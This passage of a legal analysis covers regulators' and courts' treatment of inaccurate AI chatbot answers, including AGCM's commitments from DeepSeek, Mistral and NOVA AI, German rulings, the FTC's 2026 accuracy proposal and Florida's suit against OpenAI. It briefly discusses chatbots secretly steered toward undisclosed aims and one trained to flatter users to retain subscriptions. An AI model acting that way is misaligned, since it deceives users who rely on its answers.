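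AGCM accepted the technical point, but the defence does not address the charge, which concerned what DeepSeek told its users. If a product has a fault nobody can remove, its users need a warning more. The argument would have been more useful if AGCM had accused DeepSeek of releasing a chatbot that hallucinated too much.

DeepSeek then offered commitments. It would display a permanent notice in Italian below the question box, telling users to always check the answers because they might contain inaccuracies. The registration page would show people the same warning before they signed up. DeepSeek would also translate its terms of use into Italian and show them automatically to anyone with an Italian IP address. AGCM said this would be the first time DeepSeek had adapted its site to a specific country.

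AGCM approved of the word "always" and of the express reference to inaccuracies. It also took account of the notice's colour, typeface and size, and of the link to the terms. The additional notice inside medical, legal and financial answers tells users that AI generated the answer and that they should check its accuracy. The warning that the answer may be wrong appears only in the permanent notice below.

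DeepSeek also promised to reduce the hallucinations themselves. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form on which it submitted its commitments, describes four methods: filtering low-quality material out of the training data, training the model on specially written questions and answers, penalising invented content during training, and letting the model search the web with a preference for authoritative sources. The company also promised to hold workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff.

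It is hard to tell how much this promise adds. DeepSeek said it had already taken several of the technical measures, and it gave neither a current hallucination rate nor a target. PPC Land (2026) points out that the company must report that it has carried out the measures, but does not have to show that its chatbot makes fewer errors. AGCM welcomed the promise as an experiment in how AI models might correct themselves, but said the improved warnings were already enough to resolve its original concern.

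Under AGCM's theory, a company can comply by warning people clearly, however often its chatbot is wrong. AGCM did not ask DeepSeek to publish an error rate or to tell users which kinds of question its chatbot handles badly, whereas Texas had required fuller disclosure from Pieces.

### Mistral and NOVA AI

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, offers a chatbot called Le Chat in free and paid versions. According to AGCM (2026), the company argued that everybody knows AI systems can hallucinate. It also said that its help centre had a page on the subject, that users could reach the terms of service through a pop-up when they first opened Le Chat, and that the chatbot generally suggested checking an answer or consulting a professional where necessary.

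Mistral also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply to Le Chat before May 29, 2025, when the company began promoting the service in Italy with the telephone company Iliad. It said Italians could use the site before then, but Mistral was not seeking their business. AGCM opened its case five days after the promotion began. The authority later accepted Mistral's commitments without ruling on any of these arguments.

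The argument about common knowledge could help almost any chatbot company, because if the average consumer already knows that chatbots invent things, failing to mention it may not mislead anyone. But a person can know that AI sometimes makes mistakes and still not expect one in a clear, detailed answer to a simple question. A German court has since rejected a similar argument (discussed below).

The third case concerned NOVA AI, a service run by the Turkish company ScaleUp. It gives users access to models from other developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. According to BDK Advokati, AGCM noted that ScaleUp gave no warning about hallucinations, although the developers of the underlying chatbots warned their own users.

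AGCM also objected that ScaleUp had not made clear what it was selling. The company sometimes named only ChatGPT and Gemini as the available chatbots, and at other times added Claude and DeepSeek. It did not tell subscribers which versions they would get. Users also could not easily tell that NOVA AI passed on the answer of one chatbot rather than combining the answers of several, and ScaleUp agreed to make this clear. ScaleUp also redesigned its price list so that customers could compare the features of each plan before paying.

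This second objection also has some bearing on accuracy. Someone who believed that NOVA AI combined several chatbots' answers might reasonably expect one model to catch another's mistakes, and so trust the result more than a single model's answer.

The three sets of commitments have much in common. The notices are in Italian and appear here in translation.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
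| AGCM accepted the commitments on | December 16, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | April 21, 2026 |
| Permanent notice in the chat | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | On the web: "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers." In the app: "Possible errors in answers." | "AI answers may not be accurate. Make sure the information is correct." |
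| On the registration page | The same warning | A link to the terms of service | The same warning |
| Main commitment beyond the warnings | Technical measures to reduce hallucinations | Italian translation of the whole website | Clearer description of the service and its plans |

Mistral's notice for the app is shorter because phone screens have less room. In its expanded terms of service, Mistral states that its products are not authoritative or infallible sources, and that people should not use them as their only source or as a substitute for professional advice. AGCM accepted Mistral's commitments even though the company did not promise to make Le Chat more accurate, which is further evidence that AGCM was concerned with the warning.

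The wording of all three notices is fixed, so users see the same warning below correct and invented answers and have to work out for themselves which ones need checking. AGCM judged that such notices would inform people effectively, but it reported no test of whether they change anyone's behaviour.

### The legal weight of the three decisions

Under the Consumer Code, a company that AGCM is investigating can offer commitments to change its conduct. If AGCM considers them sufficient, it can make them binding and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. AGCM did this in all three cases, so its decisions establish only that it thought the commitments removed the possible unfairness it was investigating, and no court has tested the theory behind the cases.

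The commitments still bind the companies that made them. A company that breaches them faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and after repeated breaches AGCM can suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen a case if the facts change or if a company supplied incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information. DeepSeek's commitments have no end date, but the company has no offices outside China, so AGCM might find it difficult to collect a fine.

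These decisions do not directly bind other companies, as GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out about the DeepSeek case. They do show that AGCM expects a plain warning, in the user's language, that stays visible during the conversation.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

Because the companies offered their services online, AGCM had to ask Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion in each case. AGCOM refused each time because it considered the matter to be within its own jurisdiction. AGCOM supervises the application in Italy of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people provide. In AGCOM's view, the DSA also covered the chatbots.

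DeepSeek's chatbot had a "search" button that let it consult websites and combine what it found into a single answer. In a formal decision, *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), the communications regulator AGCOM concluded that this made the chatbot a search engine built on generative AI. AGCOM cited the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which mentions that companies can use chatbots to provide online search engines. It reserved the right to take action itself and called for a new agreement with AGCM about which of them should handle such cases.

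AGCM disagreed. DeepSeek searched the web only if the user switched the function on, and even then it could answer many questions from what it had learned in training. To show how DeepSeek differed from a search engine, AGCM's officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida. DeepSeek thanked the user for asking and replied that it was well. AGCM added that the preamble to the AI Act says only that AI systems *may* be intermediary services, and that AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was one.

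AGCM's stronger argument was that the answer made no difference. The DSA leaves consumer protection law in force, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the directive on unfair practices gives way to other EU rules only if companies cannot comply with both. Nothing in the DSA prevents a chatbot company from warning its users about mistakes. The DSA's ban on deceptive interface design also supports AGCM's position, because it excludes practices that the directive already covers.

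AGCM rejected AGCOM's view and went ahead. No court has decided between them, although PPC Land describes the dispute as resolved in AGCM's favour. The outcome would matter most for a company like Mistral, which is based in France. The authorities of a company's home country normally supervise it under the DSA, so France would take the lead, whereas consumer law allows AGCM to act on behalf of Italian users itself.

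### Wrong AI answers in the German courts

The directive applies throughout the EU, so an authority in another member state could adopt AGCM's reasoning without new legislation. It would not be bound by that reasoning, and might decide, for instance, that the average consumer now knows chatbots make mistakes, or that DeepSeek's original notice was good enough in a country where most people read English.

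German courts have gone further than AGCM by ruling on the false answers themselves. The most relevant case involved a chatbot on the website of a clinic offering cosmetic treatments. When asked whether the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said they were. Neither had completed specialist training. In other answers, the chatbot credited them with specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

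The clinic argued that the false answers were not its own commercial conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously. The clinic had given the chatbot only accurate information. The judges disagreed, because the clinic had put the chatbot on its website to communicate with patients and could control how it answered. After the association complained, the clinic had quickly added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims. The judges did not decide whether a company would also be responsible for a wrong answer that a user provoked with a leading question.

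The clinic also argued, much as Mistral had, that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The judges replied that no general experience supports this. They thought many people especially trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer errors than humans. The judges cited no survey either, but German law often lets them rely on their own knowledge to decide how ordinary consumers understand a statement.

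The ruling supports holding a company responsible for its chatbot's answers under the unfair practices rules. It offers less support on implied claims of reliability, because the chatbot had made an express false claim about the doctors' qualifications. The ruling is also not final, since the court had given permission for an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

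Two weeks later a court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained that these summaries had falsely linked them to scams and subscription traps. The court granted a temporary injunction against most of the statements, based on a company's right to protect its reputation. That right is separate from consumer law, so the court did not have to consider whether anyone had made a commercial decision.

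Google argued that users should check the summaries themselves. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court rejected this because an overview reads as a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be unreliable. Users had to click on a symbol to open a menu with further information about the sources. The court's reasoning resembles AGCM's criticism of DeepSeek's terms of use, and it leaves open whether a clear warning would have helped Google. A warning might have made readers more careful, but the false accusation against the publishers would still have circulated. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was preparing to appeal.

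Two earlier rulings concerned other areas of law. In September 2025, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a court in Frankfurt dismissed an application against Google but considered that false information in AI Overviews could in principle violate antitrust law by unfairly obstructing other businesses. Vetrugno notes that a court in Hamburg applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication the same month. These cases make it harder for companies to deny responsibility for what their AI systems write, but neither court had to decide whether a confident answer implies that it is reliable.

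### What the AI Act covers, and the planned Digital Fairness Act

In BDK Advokati's view, the EU's AI Act would not by itself have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations. Its transparency rules mainly concern the origin of content. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can recognise it. The words "AI-generated" in DeepSeek's original notice gave users roughly the information these rules require, but AGCM found them inadequate as a warning about errors.

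The act does address accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. Once those rules apply, developers will have to state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use. But the instructions are for the organisation using the system, and a general-purpose chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models must also describe their models' limitations to companies that build products on them. ScaleUp, for example, might receive such a description, but the act does not require anyone to pass it on to NOVA AI's users.

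Complying with the AI Act does not protect a company from claims under other laws. In the case against Google, the Munich court held that the act did not displace German law, because the act's complaint procedure adds to the remedies people already have.

The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with manipulative design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text. The final law could include a duty to warn about AI errors, but for now an authority that wants such warnings has to argue, as AGCM did, that the existing directive already requires them.

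## The FTC's 2026 proposal: AI companies have promised their best answer

In the DoNotPay, Pieces and Workado cases, regulators relied on what each company had written about its product. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory that AI companies as a group have told the public, partly by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. On this theory, a company deceives users if it builds its chatbot to serve some other aim without telling them, even if it has never mentioned the subject.

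The theory appears in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency released the statement on July 1 after a 2–0 vote and invited comments until July 31. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

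A policy statement tells companies how an agency interprets existing law. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, by the law firm BCLP, describes such statements as normally the least binding form of guidance and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments at all. Adopting the proposal would create no new duties for AI companies. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken Section 5. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's view.

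### An order aimed at state laws

The proposal grew out of a dispute about state regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. President Trump then looked for other ways to limit those laws, and in December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Section 7 of the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of their AI models.

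The order's main example was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the president was concerned that the act could "force AI models to produce false results". An earlier order had barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". The new order extended the same idea to products that anyone can buy.

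The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. In the meantime, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a revised version. Some observers assumed that the FTC and the White House had let the matter drop (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC went ahead, arguing that the revised law still puts pressure on developers because it can make them liable for discrimination that results from how their customers use an AI product.

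This history helps explain why the FTC needed an implied claim. To argue that a state law forces companies to deceive people, the agency had to identify a promise that the altered outputs would break. AI companies rarely promise explicitly not to alter their models' outputs, and many openly say they adjust them.

### From slogans to deception

The FTC centers its argument on the assertion that AI companies have claimed "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim at "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". As evidence, it quotes marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". xAI described its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic said it had trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

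The FTC also relies on the nature of the product. Moriarty, a lawyer who once advised a former FTC chair, quotes the agency as citing "the inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems". On this view, someone who has never seen a chatbot advertisement would still expect a chatbot to work on the problem they typed in.

The FTC considers it "eminently reasonable" for users to expect answers free of hidden ideological aims, and cites a news report that people rarely check what chatbots tell them. Some commenters shared this starting point. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, wrote that people now turn to AI for financial, legal and medical help, which makes the integrity of these systems a consumer protection issue.

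If companies have promised their best answer and users expect it, secretly steering the product toward a different answer is deceptive. In one of the FTC's examples, a user asks a factual question about the past, and the developer has trained the model to distort the facts to correct "historical injustices". In others, a company changes its outputs under political pressure or to avoid liability under a state law. A company's motive makes no difference under Section 5, so neither good intentions nor obeying a state would excuse the deception.

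A company could avoid liability by telling users what its system aims at. The disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect, and a more surprising aim would require a more prominent and persistent disclosure. Neither a sentence in the terms of service nor a single notice that later marketing contradicts would be enough. These standards closely follow the FTC's older rules on small print.

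The FTC also accepts that chatbot answers serve several aims, such as brevity, clarity and relevance as well as accuracy, and that users generally expect this. In a footnote, it exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the US Constitution does not protect. In another, it takes no position on whether hidden steering might also be unfair. A finding of unfairness would require the cost-benefit test that the FTC applied to International Harvester's tractors.

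### A promise to try and a promise to be right

The FTC treats AI companies as having promised to do their best, and it acknowledges that their systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". A financial adviser makes the same kind of promise when she tells a client she will do her best. She doesn't guarantee that every investment will make money, and an honest mistake doesn't break her promise. But she does break it if she recommends a fund because it pays her a secret commission, even if the fund does well.

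Suppose two chatbots give the same wrong death toll for a famine. The first developer's training data contained little about the famine, so its model produced a plausible number. The second developer trained its model to understate the toll. Users of both chatbots have the same false belief and would lose marks for repeating it in a school essay. Under the FTC's proposal, only the second company has acted deceptively, because only the second was trying to do something other than answer the question.

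The FTC made this distinction explicit in footnote 46, writing that hallucinations do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5, because they come from "technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect" and not from a decision to pursue aims users would not expect. Arnold & Porter notes that a company that misrepresents how likely or frequent hallucinations are may still face a Section 5 claim. A hospital software company that advertised a false hallucination rate, as Texas suspected Pieces of doing, could not defend itself by saying all language models hallucinate.

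The words "resource limitations" make the footnote quite generous to companies. A company can often reduce errors by running a larger model, or by having the model check its answer before showing it, but both cost money. If the company gives its free users a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, the FTC would probably call that a resource limit. The FTC seems less likely to excuse a company that trained its chatbot to agree with users because flattered users keep their subscriptions. That aim is not political, but it is undisclosed and could make the answers worse.

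### Whether anyone has shown that the promise exists

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the theory. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that hidden aims can deceive people, and he would keep and expand the hallucination footnote. He mainly objects that the FTC assumed that a representation had been made, when its own rules require it to find one.

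The Kraft ruling lets the FTC rely on either a clear advertisement or extrinsic evidence, and Sayyed argues that the FTC had neither here. It inferred a single promise binding the whole industry from different companies' slogans. He thinks the FTC should examine each company's claims separately, and he considers several of the slogans puffery, a defence discussed below in connection with Tesla.

The FTC could reply that the claim is clear enough without a survey, because few people who read "Like an expert in your pocket" would imagine an expert with a hidden agenda. That reply might work against the company that used the slogan, but it does not apply to companies whose advertising the FTC has not examined.

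Sayyed also argues that the FTC weakened its case by acknowledging that AI systems only strive for accuracy. This seems mistaken, because the FTC says that striving is what the companies promised. The acknowledgement would be a much bigger problem if the FTC claimed that the companies had promised accurate results.

His objection about users is stronger. People who accept a chatbot's answers without checking them are relying on those answers, but we can infer little from this about what they think the developer was aiming at. A traveller may accept the exchange rate at an airport counter without comparing it to others and still know that the counter takes a cut. Chatbot users may likewise expect a developer to weigh accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC agrees that users expect some balancing of this kind, so it has to say which aims they do not expect the developer to weigh.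 It admits in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

A survey could test whether a company's advertising affects people's beliefs about whether it adjusts answers for legal, safety or political reasons. Researchers could show the advertising to one group but not to a comparison group, then ask both what they believe. The FTC cites no such work. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that commented together, found no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data in the proposal. They note that a few pages earlier, the FTC demands evidence from advertisers.

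The groups also point out that the quoted companies did not all promise the same thing. xAI offered "unfiltered" answers, while Anthropic put "safe" before "accurate". A customer who chose Claude after reading Anthropic's description had some reason to expect that safety would shape its answers. But neither company's slogan would have led a customer to expect a political slant. The FTC's theory therefore seems to fit secret political steering better than the many ordinary adjustments developers make.

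Sayyed also objects that the FTC presumed materiality, although it has said it will take "special caution" over some implied claims. But he accepts that the FTC may presume materiality for claims about a product's performance, and whether a chatbot is trying to answer the question is surely part of how it performs. He adds that the FTC usually leaves cheap, frequently used products to the market if customers can easily judge them. Many chatbots are cheap and frequently used, but users usually can't judge the answers easily, because someone who could easily spot a distorted answer would seldom have needed to ask the question.

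The FTC also offers little evidence that companies do what it fears. Sayyed says the agency's claim that they secretly train models to distort facts rests on one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies, as it did in 2025 for its study of companion chatbots.

Moriarty raises a different problem. In the tractor case, the FTC rejected the theory that a seller's pure silence can deceive, and he thinks the new theory comes close to that one. The comparison is fairest where the argument rests on the nature of chatbots. It is less fair where the FTC is interpreting slogans, because there the company has said something and the dispute is about what it meant.

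### Companies that warned of mistakes

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, argued that the major providers never promised certainty, and it cited their written warnings. OpenAI says accuracy will never reach 100%. Anthropic warns customers in its terms that outputs may contain serious inaccuracies "even if they appear accurate", and tells them to confirm outputs independently. Google warns users against relying on Gemini for professional advice, and xAI tells people in its terms not to treat Grok's outputs as the truth.

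ICLE concludes that reasonable consumers have little basis for expecting perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. This does not answer the FTC's proposal. From a warning that answers may be wrong, users learn about the limits of the technology, but not that the company has deliberately aimed at something other than the best answer. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says that her forecasts are sometimes wrong has not told her audience that she leaves out rain to please the local hotels.

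The warnings would matter more if the FTC had alleged a promise of reliable answers, since they address reliability directly. Even then, it would be a problem that most of ICLE's examples come from terms of service and similar pages that many people never open. ICLE concedes that such terms cannot always correct a misleading impression, but thinks they are far more specific than the vague marketing the FTC quotes. Italy's AGCM took a less favourable view of DeepSeek's terms, which contained one of the frankest warnings on ICLE's list.

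ICLE also expects competition to discipline companies that distort answers. It cites Google, which quickly changed its image generator in 2024 after the public criticized its ideologically charged pictures. But customers can only punish a distortion they notice. Users could see that Google's pictures were wrong, but they would find it much harder to notice that a chatbot had left a relevant study out of a summary.

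### Outputs that were never neutral

In a joint letter, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and twenty counterparts, including those of California, Colorado and New York, asked the FTC not to adopt the proposal. They agreed with part of it. They accept that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models, that consumers value accurate and reliable outputs, and that the companies may be legally accountable for their statements. (They also cautioned against the hallucination footnote, on the ground that hallucinations may come to depend on developers' design choices.)

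They disagreed about what an unaltered output would be. Developers choose the training data, decide which answers to reward and write standing instructions for the finished product. Each choice affects the answers, and so do any biases in the data. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, ZwillGen, similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

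The attorneys general add that correcting a bias can make a system more accurate. They mention a tool for predicting genetic risk that works worse for patients who are not white because its developers used racially homogeneous data. Adjusting the tool for those patients would both alter and improve its outputs. They also think that customers expect a product to comply with the law. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants presumably does not want it to reject older people illegally.

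The FTC's theory can accommodate much of this. A developer who corrects bad data is still aiming at the best answer, so the genetic tool would pose no problem. The alleged deception is that a developer pursues a different aim from the one users expect, so the theory does not require the untouched output to have been neutral.

The remaining disagreement is about adjustments that reduce accuracy. Changing a hiring tool so that it recommends equal shares of two groups may make its predictions better or worse, depending on the data and on what the employer wants to predict. The attorneys general therefore go too far when they maintain that the changes developers make to prevent harm or comply with the law never reduce accuracy. If such a change made the tool's predictions worse, the FTC could ask whether the employer knew. An employer who bought the tool because it complied with discrimination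 law could hardly claim to be surprised by the adjustment.

### Who decides what an accurate answer is

The three advocacy groups argue that the proposal would make the FTC a judge of truth and so violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to control what people and companies say. They say that an individual fact in an answer may be right or wrong, but nobody can measure the accuracy of a whole chatbot, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is accurate. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The groups think that developers' choices about training deserve the same protection, but the Court has not decided this.

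They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency announces that newspapers have implied they aim to report the truth, and that readers reasonably believe them. It then requires any newspaper with an undisclosed slant to change how it edits the news or print a prominent disclaimer that satisfies the agency. Hardly anyone would call this requirement ordinary consumer protection.

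Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Moriarty's reading supports this. He notes that the FTC applies the ban on deception to claims about AI models and does not treat the models' own statements as violations. A company could sell a chatbot with a strong political slant if it clearly disclosed the slant.

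In some cases the FTC could prove its case without judging any of the AI's answers. If a company advertised impartial election information while its internal instructions told staff to make one party look better, the advertisement and the instructions would be enough evidence. Similarly, a newspaper would be deceiving readers if it advertised independent restaurant reviews and secretly sold them. But if the FTC alleged that a chatbot had suppressed the accurate account of a disputed historical event, it would have to decide which account was accurate.

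Sayyed proposes a limit that would avoid most of these disputes. The FTC would bring cases only over facts it can verify, such as whether a chatbot followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was not supposed to use. It would not judge the quality of marriage advice or the viewpoint of an essay, which have no single best output to compare against.

The FTC's choice of examples makes the constitutional objection harder to answer. The FTC warns about "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", and exempts restrictions it approves of. Sayyed observes that a user who gets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. He argues that either both kinds of steering require disclosure or neither does, unless evidence shows that users expect one and not the other. The advocacy groups warn that a future FTC could use the same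 theory against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate science.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had earlier taken a narrower view of the agency's powers. He dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint's use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, but Moriarty notes that several states have accused Snap, Snapchat's owner, of falsely presenting the chatbot as safe for children. He finds the dissent hard to reconcile with the new proposal if the federal complaint resembled theirs.

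The required disclosure raises a separate free-speech issue. US courts generally allow the government to make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". An announcement that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither, and the advocacy groups compare it to a forced profession of belief. They would be more comfortable with rules requiring companies to publish their training data sources or system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question). They also see a possible case for requiring model cards, short documents that describe a model in a standard format. They do not think benchmarks are reliable enough yet for mandatory disclosure, but would let companies use them to support voluntary claims. A plain warning that answers may be wrong is easier to defend as factual, and New York has tried to require one, as discussed below.

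### The attempt to override state laws

Federal law can override, or "preempt", a state law that conflicts with it, and the White House had asked for the proposal mainly to argue that Section 5 preempts certain state laws. The FTC wrote that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, but it identified no state law that does so. Sayyed, ICLE and the attorneys general all reject the argument. Sayyed notes that a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its users that it had adjusted the outputs, which by the FTC's own reasoning would prevent deception. Arnold & Porter suggests a possible reply, that a state law might encourage adjustments that companies find difficult to disclose fully, and so obstruct the federal law's purpose. But courts have become sceptical of arguments from broad statutory purposes, and Ferguson, as Virginia's solicitor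 general, called this form of preemption "an incoherent doctrine". A policy statement cannot settle the question, because only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state's.

### What the FTC would be conceding

If the FTC adopted the proposal unchanged, anyone arguing that chatbots imply reliability could quote it on several points. The FTC would have accepted that a company's general slogans and the nature of its product can imply a claim, and that this can be shown without a survey of what consumers understood. It demanded more evidence than that in the Alaskan crafts case. It would also have accepted that people who trust a chatbot's answers can be acting reasonably, and that a warning in the terms of service does little to correct a misleading impression.

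Moriarty thinks the same reasoning could support many other implied claims, for instance that a chatbot recommends products for the user's benefit rather than an advertiser's, or that its developer keeps personal data reasonably secure. He doubts the current FTC will pursue AI companies aggressively, but later commissioners could build on the theory.

The hallucination footnote would rule out a case based only on a chatbot having invented something, but not necessarily one based on the impression that it seldom does. The FTC has left room for claims that a company misrepresented the frequency of hallucinations, and under ordinary deception law a misrepresentation can be implied. If a company's advertising and the design of its chatbot together suggested that invented answers were rare when they were common, the violation would be creating that impression, and the hallucinations would be evidence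 that it was false.

Whoever brings that case would still have to show that users understood the company to be making a claim about results. The FTC has recognised only a promise to try, and a company could quote the FTC's remark that AI systems strive for accuracy without guaranteeing it. Users may assume that a well-funded company's best effort produces reliable answers, but the FTC has not said that they do and has gathered no evidence on it.

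A court could also disregard the proposal, whether or not the FTC adopts it. The proposal might have more influence on state officials, because many states modelled their consumer protection laws on the FTC Act. The twenty-one attorneys general opposed it, but they agreed with the FTC that people rely on what AI companies say about their models. They can bring cases under their own states' laws.

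## Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI a month before the FTC published its proposal. The state's attorney general alleged that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as dependable for most of daily life while knowing that it often gets things wrong. Eight more states sued the company in October 2026, mainly over its public statements about safety.

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in a circuit court in Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Most of the complaint concerns harm to children, suicides, and killings that users allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help, and only a few pages contain accusations about reliability.

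### How Florida turns many advertisements into one claim

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes a campaign called "Generations of Farming", which showed ChatGPT helping a family run a 2,000-acre farm by recording harvests, making planting maps, diagnosing crop problems and keeping the business records. Another campaign showed it writing code, setting prices, diagnosing mechanical faults and dealing with staff for a family tamale business. Other advertisements showed it fixing cars and drawing up self-care plans, and some of OpenAI's social media posts presented it as a way to manage health care. Florida says none of these advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong.

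The state also cites several written claims. In July 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks on a computer, did much better than humans on realistic data science tasks. It also promoted a "deep research" function that reads online sources and writes a report with citations. Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which OpenAI may defend as puffery (discussed below in connection with Tesla).

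Florida combines these messages into one implied claim. A single advertisement conveys that ChatGPT can help on a farm. A long series of advertisements in which unrelated jobs all go well suggests that it can help with almost any job, and Altman's remark suggests that the help will be expert. Florida concludes that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as "a reliable aid for almost any of life's daily affairs".

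The state needs such a broad claim because most of its evidence of errors comes from other kinds of work. It cites chatbots' mistakes about the news, bad tax advice, and court fines for lawyers who relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. It does not mention a misdiagnosed crop or a botched car repair in this part of the complaint. If the farming campaign claimed only that ChatGPT is good at farm work, an invented court case would not show the claim was false.

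The evidence matches the advertising better on health, where Florida can compare OpenAI's posts with a study of chatbots' medical advice (one of several error-rate studies discussed below). It may also match on research, since citations to nonexistent cases count against a company that promises reports with citations, though the lawyers may not have been using the deep research function.

OpenAI's best reply is probably that versatility and reliability are different qualities. Someone who watches ChatGPT do ten jobs learns that it can attempt all of them, but may form no view about how often it succeeds. Florida cites no survey of what viewers understood when it describes the advertisements. Few people will have seen all of them, which is also a problem for Florida because a court usually assesses the net impression of an advertisement as a consumer meets it. Someone who saw only the tamale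 campaign did not see the farm advertisement. Florida could answer that even the tamale campaign covered several unrelated jobs.

### What Florida has to prove

Under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's, but the practice must be likely to mislead consumers to their detriment. In its deception count, the state accuses OpenAI of:

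- falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe;
- falsely representing that it can carry out complex tasks, while knowing that it often gives inaccurate, false or dangerous information;
- falsely representing that it has human characteristics, through its use of "I" and emotional language;
- falsely representing that it goes through adequate safety testing;
- failing to warn of its dangers.

The accusation about complex tasks concerns reliability, but Florida has worded it awkwardly. A product can be capable of complex tasks and still fail at them often, so OpenAI could defend the statement by pointing to complex tasks ChatGPT has completed. The state comes closer to its real complaint in a separate count on unconscionable practices, where it accuses OpenAI of offering a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". But that count is an indirect way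 to challenge an advertisement, because Florida must show that users lacked a meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI.

The accusation about human characteristics goes further than the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Workado because it treats the way a chatbot talks as a representation by the company. But the alleged message is that ChatGPT has human feelings, not that its answers are correct. Florida cites an experiment in which people mistook one of OpenAI's models for a human more often than they recognised the human. The participants had to guess which of two partners was the machine, whereas ChatGPT users already know they are talking to one, though they may still respond to its warmth.

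The Florida statute requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret Section 5. A Florida judge could therefore follow the Kraft ruling and find an implied claim without a survey. The state also does not need to find someone who believed the campaign and was harmed, such as a farmer who lost a crop. To cover the free version of ChatGPT, the state argues that people who pay no money still provide valuable data.

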